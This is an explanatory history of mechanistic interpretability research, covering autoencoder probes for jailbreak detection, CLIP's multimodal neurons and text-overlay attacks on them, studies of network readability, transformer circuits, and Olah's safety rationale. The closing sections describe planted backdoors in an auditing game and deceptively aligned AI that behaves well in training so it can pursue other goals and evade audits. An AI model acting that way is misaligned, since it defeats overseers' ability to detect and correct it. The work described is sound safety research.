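A tool can be useful even if it doesn't find the true units of a network. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on recognizing harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and tested the classifiers on others. The test also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of the text's key words.

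Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations that researchers fit to labeled examples. It was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team gave this line of research a lower priority, citing its own failures and similar ones by other groups.

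Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost this comparison. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it uses only a few understandable concepts, and it may not, however good the concepts are. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a direct test of whether the features are real. But the DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether autoencoders help with a task that matters, and on this one a simpler method was clearly better. One of them compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which make partial sense of data without finding its true structure. Marks largely agreed, and thought people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features should be disappointed.

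The most promising uses are in exploration, where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. In the DeepMind study, the team used autoencoder features to discover that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before the comparison, but thought simpler methods might also have exposed the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic reported experimenting with autoencoder features, among other methods, as tools for investigating the behavior of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

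Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that some apparent disagreements come from comparing studies with different goals and baselines. For example, one study improved multilingual search by removing features that identify the language of a text, while another tried to control the language a model writes in by strengthening such features. In the second study, autoencoder features scored 42.3 and a direct edit of the activations scored 84.5. They also warn that an edit can change a model's behavior through a route the model doesn't normally use. A feature can therefore be useful for control even if the explanation of its role in the model is wrong.

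Circuits research has to make sense of the weights between features as well as find the features. Suppose a later neuron should respond only to feature A from the earlier example, so its weights on the two neurons are 1 and 0. The features' connections to it are then 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. The negative connections exist only because the three features share two neurons, but they make B and C appear to inhibit the later neuron. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining circuits in general. To avoid them, Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs, which explain a model's behavior on one example at a time.

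## Multimodal neurons (2021): do more capable networks become easier to read?

InceptionV1 was already six years old when the Circuits thread began, and far more capable networks existed. Olah thought those networks might be easier to understand than InceptionV1, at least up to a point.

In 2019 Olah hypothesized that as models become more capable, they get harder to read, then easier, then harder again. The simplest models are easy to read. If a model predicts the price of a house as 50,000 + 3,000 × floor area, anyone can see that each extra square meter adds 3,000. Somewhat more capable models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes. With more capacity the concepts become clearer, up to about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, so people would need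 more and more effort to understand them.

The evidence was that InceptionV1 seemed easier to read than AlexNet, its less accurate predecessor. This is weak support for a curve that changes direction twice. The networks differ in design as well as capability, and the comparison relied on the impressions of people who had studied them.

### Learning from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, gave researchers a more capable network to study. OpenAI reported that CLIP matched ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and beat existing systems on harder tests that included sketches, cartoons and statues of objects.

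CLIP learned from images and their captions on the internet rather than from images labeled with a fixed list of classes. One half of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for a text. An image and a text score higher together the more closely their lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Training raises each image's score with its own caption relative to its scores with other captions.

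Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 4 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with two others. Converted to probabilities, these scores give the right caption a probability of 94 percent. If the right caption had scored only 1, its probability would have been 42 percent, and training would have changed the weights more. After training, anyone can make a classifier by writing a caption for each class and choosing the caption that scores highest with a given image.

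In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image half of CLIP, mostly in a medium-sized version of the model and with a focus on the last convolutional layer. For each neuron, they looked at feature visualizations, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when written out as images.

They also developed a way to steer visualizations toward a theme, such as faces or logos. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the theme from activations in earlier layers, then added a term to the objective that favored the theme wherever it also helped to activate the neuron. This let them make a separate picture for each kind of image a neuron responds to. But they struggled to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models, and did not know why.

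### A neuron for Spider-Man

One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues called such neurons multimodal. By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. The closest parallel was a neuron in a human brain that Quiroga and colleagues had described in 2005. It responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

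Other CLIP neurons responded to emotions, religions, seasons, art styles or regions of the world. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognize and represents them by combining several neurons. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model. To study that neuron across its range of activation, the team labeled about 650 images without seeing how strongly each one activated it. Over 90 percent of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly.

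Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76 percent of them interpretable. Another 18 percent were polysemantic but had clear separate meanings, and the team could not yet make sense of the remaining 6 percent. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent.

The neurons also helped explain what the network does. A classifier that used only about three of them per ImageNet class had the right class among its top five answers 56.4 percent of the time, which is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few neurons. The team also found that CLIP represents less common emotions by combining simpler ones, so that "bored" is roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy". As a check, the researchers raised the activation of the main neuron in each combination on a blank image, and the score for the emotion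 went up.

A neuron's strongest activations could still mislead researchers about what it usually responded to. One neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its much more common medium activations seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. The 76 percent figure comes from an analysis that relied on strong activations, so it may include neurons whose weaker activations respond to something different. The team also found no neuron for some concepts. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the team found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a meaningful combination of neurons that would explain this.

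Goh told Fortune (2021) that the results were "maybe evidence" that neural networks are "not as incomprehensible as we might think". The results show that a network can become much more capable and still have many neurons that people can name. They are weaker evidence that capability caused this, because nobody had rated a sample of InceptionV1's neurons in the same way, and CLIP had learned from captions, which express concepts that people have words for.

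Captions may not be essential, however. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports neurons of this kind in language models that were trained only on text before researchers connected them to an image network. Changing the neurons' activations could remove a concept from the system's captions.

### When a word overrides the picture

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else might fool the network. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing short text at eight fixed positions on ImageNet photographs. When they printed "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua, the network gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7 percent, and the probability of "chihuahua" fell from 17.5 to 1.5 percent.

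They tried each text on 1,000 photographs and counted a success only if the text changed the answer to the intended class.

| Text | Intended class | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4 |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5 |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4 |

The most effective text fooled CLIP 97 percent of the time while changing about 7 percent of the pixels. Handwritten labels on real objects could also fool it.

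The team found "shark" by trying the names of ImageNet classes, but found the other three texts in the table by looking at neurons. The neuron for piggy banks, for example, also responded to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. This is good evidence that the team had understood something about these neurons, because few people would otherwise expect dollar signs to make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. But the team selected the attacks that worked and did not report how many of its guesses failed.

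The network had also learned associations that nobody had intended. One neuron responded to the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". A neuron for illegal immigration responded to Latin America, and OpenAI reported one that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. To check that the association between terrorism and Islam wasn't limited to one neuron, the team compared the whole layer's activations for images of different words. Apart from words containing "terror", the word most similar to "terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

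*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* treats neurons for sensitive topics only as warning signs, because having such a neuron doesn't by itself make the network's decisions prejudiced. A neuron for hate speech might help the network match a hateful image with a caption that rejects it. Finding out whether a neuron contributes to prejudiced decisions would require tracing how later computations use it.

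### Does readability depend on varied training data?

Another explanation for CLIP's readable neurons is that it learned from an enormous variety of images. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already proposed a link between variety and readability in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They studied a network that learned to play the video game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. The player has to reach a coin while avoiding saws and moving enemies. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can choose how many different ones the network trains on.

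The researchers grouped the activations of one layer into features, using the matrix factorization from Building Blocks on attributions instead of activations. The features corresponded to objects such as coins, saws and enemies. To test this interpretation, they changed the weights so that the next layer could no longer use the saw feature. The share of levels that the player lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while the rates of other kinds of failure hardly changed. The original network lost 32.2 percent of levels to saws when the saws were invisible, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them.

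Only the third of the network's five convolutional layers had features that were easy to read. It was also the layer that detected objects, and the game randomized how objects were arranged. The researchers therefore suggested that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at that level. A network can memorize a few game levels, but if it is trained on thousands, it has to learn to recognize objects such as saws.

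They trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers, who were not told how many levels each network had trained on, then judged how many of eight features in each network were interpretable. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same objects and affected the network's estimate of success in a sensible way.

| Training levels | Features rated interpretable (percent, average) | New levels completed (percent, average) |
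|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 63 |
| 300 | 13 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 74 |
| 3,000 | 35 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 97 |
| 30,000 | 85 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 84 | 99 |

The trend is clear, although the ratings are noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75 percent. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was obvious. Hilton and colleagues still considered the hypothesis "highly unproven". The averages also suggest that readability doesn't simply rise with performance, because between 100 and 1,000 levels the networks became better at new levels without becoming more readable.

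All these networks had the same design and size, so differences in capacity can't explain the result. If the hypothesis holds outside CoinRun, networks trained on larger and more varied collections of images should be easier to interpret.

### Measuring readability

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks using the Tübingen group's two-choice test, in which people see reference images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then predict its response to new photographs. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two were trained like CLIP, on 400 million captioned images. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, most chosen at random.

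With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1, and the newest designs did slightly worse. More weights or training images made no noticeable difference to the average. In the two networks trained on captions, however, later layers were clearly more readable than earlier ones. This fits the CLIP study, which looked at a late layer, and suggests that the readable neurons it found there were not typical of the whole network.

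The test measures whether people can recognize what activates a unit very strongly. Participants don't have to name the feature or explain how the network uses it. When the researchers chose two new photographs with slightly less extreme activations, accuracy dropped sharply for both networks they tested. The test also covers only single units, so a network could have clear features and still score badly if it spread each feature over several neurons.

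AlexNet was not among the nine networks, so the study didn't test the comparison that had led Olah to the hypothesis. But the study is fairly strong evidence against the idea that neurons in image networks kept getting easier to understand after InceptionV1.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. Suppose one new photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while the other has averages of 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the program picks the first photograph. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with those of human participants.

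This let Zimmermann and colleagues score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored as the most readable. More accurate networks tended to be less readable, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Within a single network, the readability score jumped early in training and then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suspected that more complex detectors were replacing simple ones for colors and shapes. Wider layers, however, tended to be more readable, which supports the part of Olah's hypothesis about capacity.

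A score based on how alike images look may underrate how interpretable abstract neurons are. A spider, a man in a red costume and a printed word look little alike, but a person can see why one neuron would respond to all three. The negative correlation could therefore partly reflect a change from visual features to conceptual ones.

### Features instead of neurons

Later studies addressed some of these objections. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) first checked the two-choice test by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about a unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for one network and 53.6 percent for another, apparently because seeing what did not strongly activate the unit helped them rule out a photograph. In the 2023 study,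 the first network had scored 83 percent and the second 80 percent. Subtracting these baselines reverses their order, so small differences between networks in that study mean little.

Colin and colleagues designed a different test and applied it to features from sparse autoencoders, which avoids the problem of features spread over several neurons. They showed participants what activates a feature and asked them to click where it would be active in a new photograph. In a separate test, participants described the feature in words. The researchers compared two image networks trained on labeled photographs with four newer general-purpose ones.

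| Network | Training | Clicking score (50 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 |

All four general-purpose networks scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. Participants also described these networks' features less accurately and agreed on the descriptions less often. They were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score, so confidence is a poor guide to understanding. Readability had no significant correlation with performance on any of three visual tasks, but six networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The test also used ImageNet photographs and features that matter for ImageNet classes, which may have favored the networks trained on labels.

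Colin and colleagues suggested that general-purpose networks may develop "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people, which would fit the far end of Olah's curve. Features were easier to read when their activity was confined to a small part of the image, and this locality predicted readability better than capability did. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was among the most capable of the six networks and clearly more readable than DINOv2. This suggests that how a network is trained can affect its readability more than how capable it is.

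*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) partly supports the hypothesis. It used computed measures of readability and found that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower, as Olah would have expected. But vision transformers, a newer design used by all six networks in the 2026 study, also usually scored lower.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) may reconcile these findings. It examines neurons that recur in separately trained networks, in both vision and language models. As models grow, these neurons become more numerous and more selective, but make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose a small network has 100 of them among 1,000 neurons and a large one has 500 among 10,000. Someone who explores the large network will find more of these neurons, but a random sample of the same size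 will contain fewer on average. If the recurring neurons are also the readable ones, this could explain why researchers who looked for clear neurons were more optimistic than those who tested random ones.

Evidence on the readability of language models is still limited. *SAIF* (2025) reports that a small autoencoder found hardly any interpretable features in a model with 2 billion weights, but small autoencoders worked well on models with 8 and 9 billion. A larger autoencoder also worked on the smallest model, so the difference may be due as much to the autoencoder as to the models.

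*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes a better tool for reading a model from a more readable model. When a larger autoencoder recovers more and finer features from a given language model, only the tool has improved. The study instead tests whether language models built with a component for concepts become more readable with more computing power. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had argued for this kind of approach in 2023, concluding that networks would have to be designed to be readable because scale alone would not make them so.

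## Transformer circuits (2021): the move to Anthropic and to language models

Critics had long argued that success with image networks would not carry over to language, to very large models or to planning. Their point about size was hard to dismiss, because the largest circuit anyone had carefully worked out, the curve circuit, had about 50,000 weights, while OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion. The circuits approach got its first serious test on language in 2021, after Olah had moved to Anthropic, a new company.

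### A new company and a new object of study

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, when he left with Amodei and other colleagues to found Anthropic. The company introduced itself publicly in May 2021 and had 17 employees in the middle of that year. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may put a stated mission ahead of shareholder value. Amodei recalls that the founders made mechanistic interpretability central to the company's direction and decided to apply it to language.

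Olah gave several reasons for working on large models. Some large models gave false answers to questions that they answered correctly when asked differently. Nobody could study this problem in small models, which struggled to write anything coherent. Olah also estimated that researchers elsewhere would get access to large models one to three years late, often without the specialized software these models require. Some people worried that another company training large models would speed up a dangerous race. Olah sympathized, but thought such models were coming anyway and that safety research had to stop lagging behind them.

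The new team was largely a different group of people. Olah is the only main author from the Circuits thread among the 25 Anthropic researchers who wrote the team's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021). Goh, Cammarata and Voss appear in the acknowledgments. The paper set out to do for language models what the thread had done for InceptionV1. Olah's argument about access hardly applied to it, because a university laboratory could have trained its models, although experiments on larger models had informed the team's ideas.

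### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a logit for every token that could come next. The models in the paper had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Like GPT-3, they were transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then calculates a result from these lists and adds it to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at each position by a table of weights, the unembedding, to get the logits.

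Ordinary transformers alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP layer consists of neurons much like those in an image network and processes each position separately. Without attention heads, the model could use only the current token to predict the next one.

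Each layer adds its output to the stream, so it can affect any later layer directly. Suppose an early head adds multiples of (1, 0) to the stream and a head ten layers later multiplies the stream by (3, 5). The connection between them is 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 3. Elhage and colleagues call such a connection a virtual weight, because the model's file doesn't contain it and researchers have to calculate it.

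### Taking a small model apart

A transformer with no layers can only embed the current token and unembed it again, so at best it learns which tokens tend to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Adding one attention layer, but no MLP layer, gives the simplest model that can use context. Write e for the embedding, u for the unembedding, and a and b for what two heads do. The stream contains the embedding plus whatever the heads add, so the model computes

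u × (1 + a + b) × e = u × e + u × a × e + u × b × e

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the logits, and each of the others is a path through one head. In full, the logits at position i are

logits(i) = W_U W_E t(i) + sum over heads h and positions j of A_h(i, j) × W_U W_OV,h W_E t(j)

Here t(i) is a list with a 1 for the token at position i and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, W_E is the embedding, and W_U is the unembedding. A_h(i, j) is the share of head h's attention at position i that goes to position j.

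The formula separates each head into two circuits. The query-key circuit determines A, or where the head attends. The output-value circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, determines how attending to a token changes the logits. Researchers can study the circuits separately because the logits are a linear function of the tokens once the attention is fixed. If they run the model once to record the attention and then again with the attention fixed at the recorded values, the effects of the heads on the logits in the second run add up.

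Both circuits are tables with a row and a column for every token, so their entries can be interpreted without feature visualization. For example, a tokenizer may treat " Ralph" as one token after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit for "alph". Elhage and colleagues call this kind of pattern a skip-trigram. They found that most heads in one-layer models mainly copy earlier tokens to places where those tokens are plausible. In one model, 10 of 12 heads did this according to a measure based on the eigenvalues of the output-value table. Positive eigenvalues roughly mean that groups of tokens raise their own logits. The researchers considered this strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it seems to copy.

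The split between the two circuits also explains a strange kind of mistake. Suppose a head helps with the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". It gives half its attention to "keep" from both "in" and "at". Full attention to "keep" would add 4 to each of the logits for "mind" and "bay".

| Text so far | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | +2 | +2 |
| keep … at | +2 | +2 |

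The head can't raise the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" without also raising that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. This is a good early example of explaining a model's failure using its weights, although they didn't measure how much the errors hurt performance.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. How the algorithm works is no longer a mystery, but a single table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

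### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what the first layer has added to the stream. This can affect what a head searches for (the query), what it compares the query with at each earlier position (the key), or what it copies (the value). In the two-layer model the team studied most closely, the important effect was on the keys, and it produced what the team called induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will come next.

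Suppose the text so far is "Mr Dursley and Mrs D", and the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At every position, a head in the first layer adds information about the previous token. The induction head in the second layer then searches for a position where the previous token was "D".

| Position | Token | Previous token, from the first layer | Match with "D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none | 0 |
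| 2 | D | Mr | 0 |
| 3 | urs | D | 5 |
| 4 | ley | urs | 0 |
| 5 | and | ley | 0 |
| 6 | Mrs | and | 0 |
| 7 | D | Mrs | 0 |

To turn the match scores into shares of attention, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Position 3 gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 6), or 96 percent. If full attention to "urs" would add 4 to its logit, the head adds about 3.8, and the model will probably predict "urs". Once "urs" is the current token, the head attends to position 4 in the same way, and the model predicts "ley". When nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

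A single layer can't do this, because the key at position 3 contains only "urs", not the token before it. A one-layer model can still attend from "D" to "urs" if "urs" often followed "D" in its training data, but it can't use the fact that "urs" followed "D" earlier in this text.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The statistics of ordinary language don't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places, which is strong evidence about what they do. The researchers then examined the weights to check how the heads do it. If the explanation is correct, the query-key circuit has to match identical tokens by way of the previous-token head, and the output-value circuit has to copy. By the eigenvalue measure, every induction head did both to an extreme degree. The check was partly circular, because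 the team had picked these heads for their strong connections to the first layer. But the result could still have contradicted the explanation, because a strong connection can have negative eigenvalues as easily as positive ones.

The team later found a bug in its software that had hidden some of the connections between heads, making the circuit look simpler than it was. The main explanation still held, but the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

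Induction heads also form in large language models. In the 2023 talk, Olah said nearly all of them appear within a short period of training, causing a visible bump in the curve of the model's errors. Olah also cited evidence that a more general version of these heads drives much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones.

### What carried over from vision

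The basic method carried over well. The team again read an algorithm from the weights of a small part of a network, worked out what it should do and checked the prediction. Attention heads also have something in common with the grids of weights in an image network. A head that always attends to the previous token works like a single cell in such a grid, and Elhage and colleagues showed that a sum of heads that each attend at a fixed distance can reproduce any convolution. Other heads attend to whichever token meets a condition, such as being the last verb.

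Feature visualization didn't carry over to language models, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change the word "cat" slightly toward "dog". But with text, researchers can edit a word and immediately see how a neuron's activation changes.

The single neuron was also no longer the natural unit. Nothing like a ReLU acts on the residual stream, so it has no privileged basis. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

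The MLP neurons should have been easier to interpret, because an activation function acts on each of them. But the team made little progress, except with some neurons about 5 percent of the way through the model, which responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. Olah suggested that language models contain much more superposition than vision models. Superposition works best for rare features, and a particular person's name may come up once in a hundred million tokens, whereas almost every photograph has many vertical edges. A language model also needs far more concepts than a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. This explanation fits the toy experiments on superposition, but for large models it was still a hypothesis.

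### What the framework left out

Elhage and colleagues studied only models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. GPT-3 has 96 attention layers, each followed by an MLP layer. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, and many attention heads interact with them, so the framework could explain less than a third of such a model. The team called this a major weakness. The paper is also hard to read. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda calls it the coolest paper he has had the privilege of working on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing", and he recorded a three-hour commentary to help readers.

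The work therefore answered only part of the critics' objection. People could understand an algorithm in a language model, but the model was tiny and the algorithm repeated sequences, which isn't planning. Anthropic later used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and in 2025 it used attribution graphs to trace how a language model planned rhymes in advance when writing poetry.

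As more researchers took up the approach, the word "circuit" changed meaning. In *Zoom In* it meant features and the weights between them, but in research on language models it often means a set of heads and layers that can reproduce the model's behavior on one task. Researchers usually test whether the set is necessary and sufficient for the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that such tests provide little evidence about whether the circuit is specific to that task. If a model needs the same heads for addition, spelling and translation, removing them will ruin its addition, but calling them an addition circuit would be misleading. The curve detectors had faced a stricter test, because the team also had to explain what the individual weights were for.

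### Who was there first?

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who first used it publicly in the Circuits thread. In 2020, interpretability research on image networks mostly meant saliency maps, which were attracting growing skepticism, and Olah wanted to distinguish circuits research from them. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition, comparing the work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

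The name has since acquired at least four meanings.

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's weights or activations |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

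The cultural meanings arose because other researchers had looked inside language models before the circuits researchers did. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing analyses of how neural networks represent grammar since at least 2016. They held their first large workshop on the subject in 2018, and by 2020 their main conference had a track for it. They had studied attention heads, single neurons and linear probes, often with experiments that changed a network's activations to test for causes. The circuits approach departed from the usual methods in vision, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its goals and methods directly continued existing work in language.

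Many of the newcomers came to the field from outside NLP, often because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication because they feared it would help others build more capable systems. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. When the newcomers' papers began to appear at academic conferences, these researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing NLP's tools and ignoring its literature. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also reports the newcomers' reply that detailed mechanistic explanations offered deeper insight into how models behave.

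The complaint is fair about the field as a whole. Activation patching, for example, replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run. Two groups had used it in 2020, but Nanda's popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper. The neglect also hurt the research. NLP researchers had learned by 2019 that a badly designed probe can seem to find more information in random representations than in trained ones. Researchers studying sparse autoencoders later ran into a similar problem with models whose weights were random.

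The complaint is less fair to the 2021 paper. Elhage and colleagues discussed earlier research on attention heads and said they were following its lead. They also acknowledged that most of their mathematics was not new, and that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same division into paths. Their own contribution was an explanation of how two heads work together, which Saphra and Wiegreffe agree went beyond earlier studies of individual heads.

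Many NLP researchers have since adopted the name, partly because it attracts students and funding. *Unboxing the Black Box* expresses more doubt that the name has caught on in academia. The original distinction has faded, since researchers who call their work mechanistic now use gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah had wanted to set circuits apart from.

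## The case for alignment (2019): opacity as a problem that research could solve

By late 2019 Olah had spent nearly seven years trying to understand what happens inside neural networks. He had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but he had never explained in full how understanding networks could make AI safer. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger did so that November in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, after long discussions with Olah. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.) Hubinger presented the post as his interpretation of Olah's views. Olah replied that it was pretty accurate, and said much of the thinking came from colleagues at OpenAI and the wider *Distill* circle, not all of whom shared his views on safety.

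Olah thought research could overcome the opacity of neural networks, which earlier alignment agendas had mostly accepted and planned around. He saw this as one of his biggest differences with other people in AI safety.

### Translating a network into code

A compiler turns code that people write into machine instructions that are very hard to read. Olah imagined the reverse, translating a trained network into code that people can understand. The code might be gigantic, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network, whereas most other interpretability research only approximated what a network does in particular cases. Olah's confidence came from the features his team had found. If networks learn meaningful features, people willing to inspect every neuron should be able to complete the translation.

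The computer engineer Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant. Neural networks compute with continuous quantities, while a program like the Linux kernel works in discrete steps. Dai didn't see how code like the kernel's could exactly reproduce a network's outputs, or how it could capture the important parts if it didn't.

Gabriel Goh answered that exact equality is nearly impossible because computers round numbers. The Clarity team's working test was whether the readable version could replace the original network without changing its final accuracy. This test leaves some room to simplify. If a neuron computes max(0, 1.97a + 0.004b − 1.02), a translator might write max(0, 2a − 1), as long as the network still classifies images equally well. Goh also pointed out that people can understand numerical programs such as SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding distinctive points in images.

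This is a good answer to Dai's question, and the handwritten curve detectors later gave it some support. But accuracy is an average, so it is a weak test for safety. If a network misbehaves on one image in a million, a test set of 50,000 images has only about a 5 percent chance of containing such an image. Even then, a translation that left out the misbehavior would differ from the network on just one answer. A translation could therefore pass Goh's test while omitting the misbehavior an auditor most needed to see.

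Translation might also get harder as AI improves. If Olah was right that networks become less readable once they pass about human level, the method might work for the first AGI but not for long afterwards. Hubinger, however, thought readability might not decline if overseers had AI systems to help them.

### Auditing before release

Hubinger listed four ways interpretability could help, starting with the one Olah considered most important. Developers would examine what an AI had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous, they could throw the system away and try again. Olah compared this to a mulligan, a golf shot retaken without penalty. Ideally, developers would audit a system throughout its development.

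*Transparency and AGI safety* (2021), a review of the circuits program, describes a hypothetical AI meant to run a paperclip factory. Its developers read its weights, discover that it has been learning how to make biological weapons, and decide not to put it in charge. The review also explains why other methods may not be enough. Developers can search for inputs that make a system fail and train it on those, but they can't be sure of finding every failure. Mathematical verification requires a description of all possible inputs, which is hard to write when the range of inputs is enormous. This is a decent argument that some kind of interpretability is necessary, unless someone thinks of a better method. The review also acknowledges that nobody is close to being able to read all of a network's knowledge from its weights.

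Auditing works only if the tools find problems reliably. The Clarity team measured its progress with an exercise it called the auditing game. One researcher modifies a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives only the modified network and must work out what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the images it gets wrong. This is a much harder standard than most circuits research had to meet, because an auditor has to find the problem wherever it is and can't just choose neurons that look promising, as someone studying curve detectors can.

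Hubinger conceded when presenting the idea that auditing also assumes the AI isn't trying to deceive the tools. An audit could catch an AI that had accidentally learned a slightly wrong goal, but it might fail against one that behaved well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Alignment researchers call such a system deceptively aligned, and it is the kind of failure many of them worry about most.

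### Designing networks deliberately

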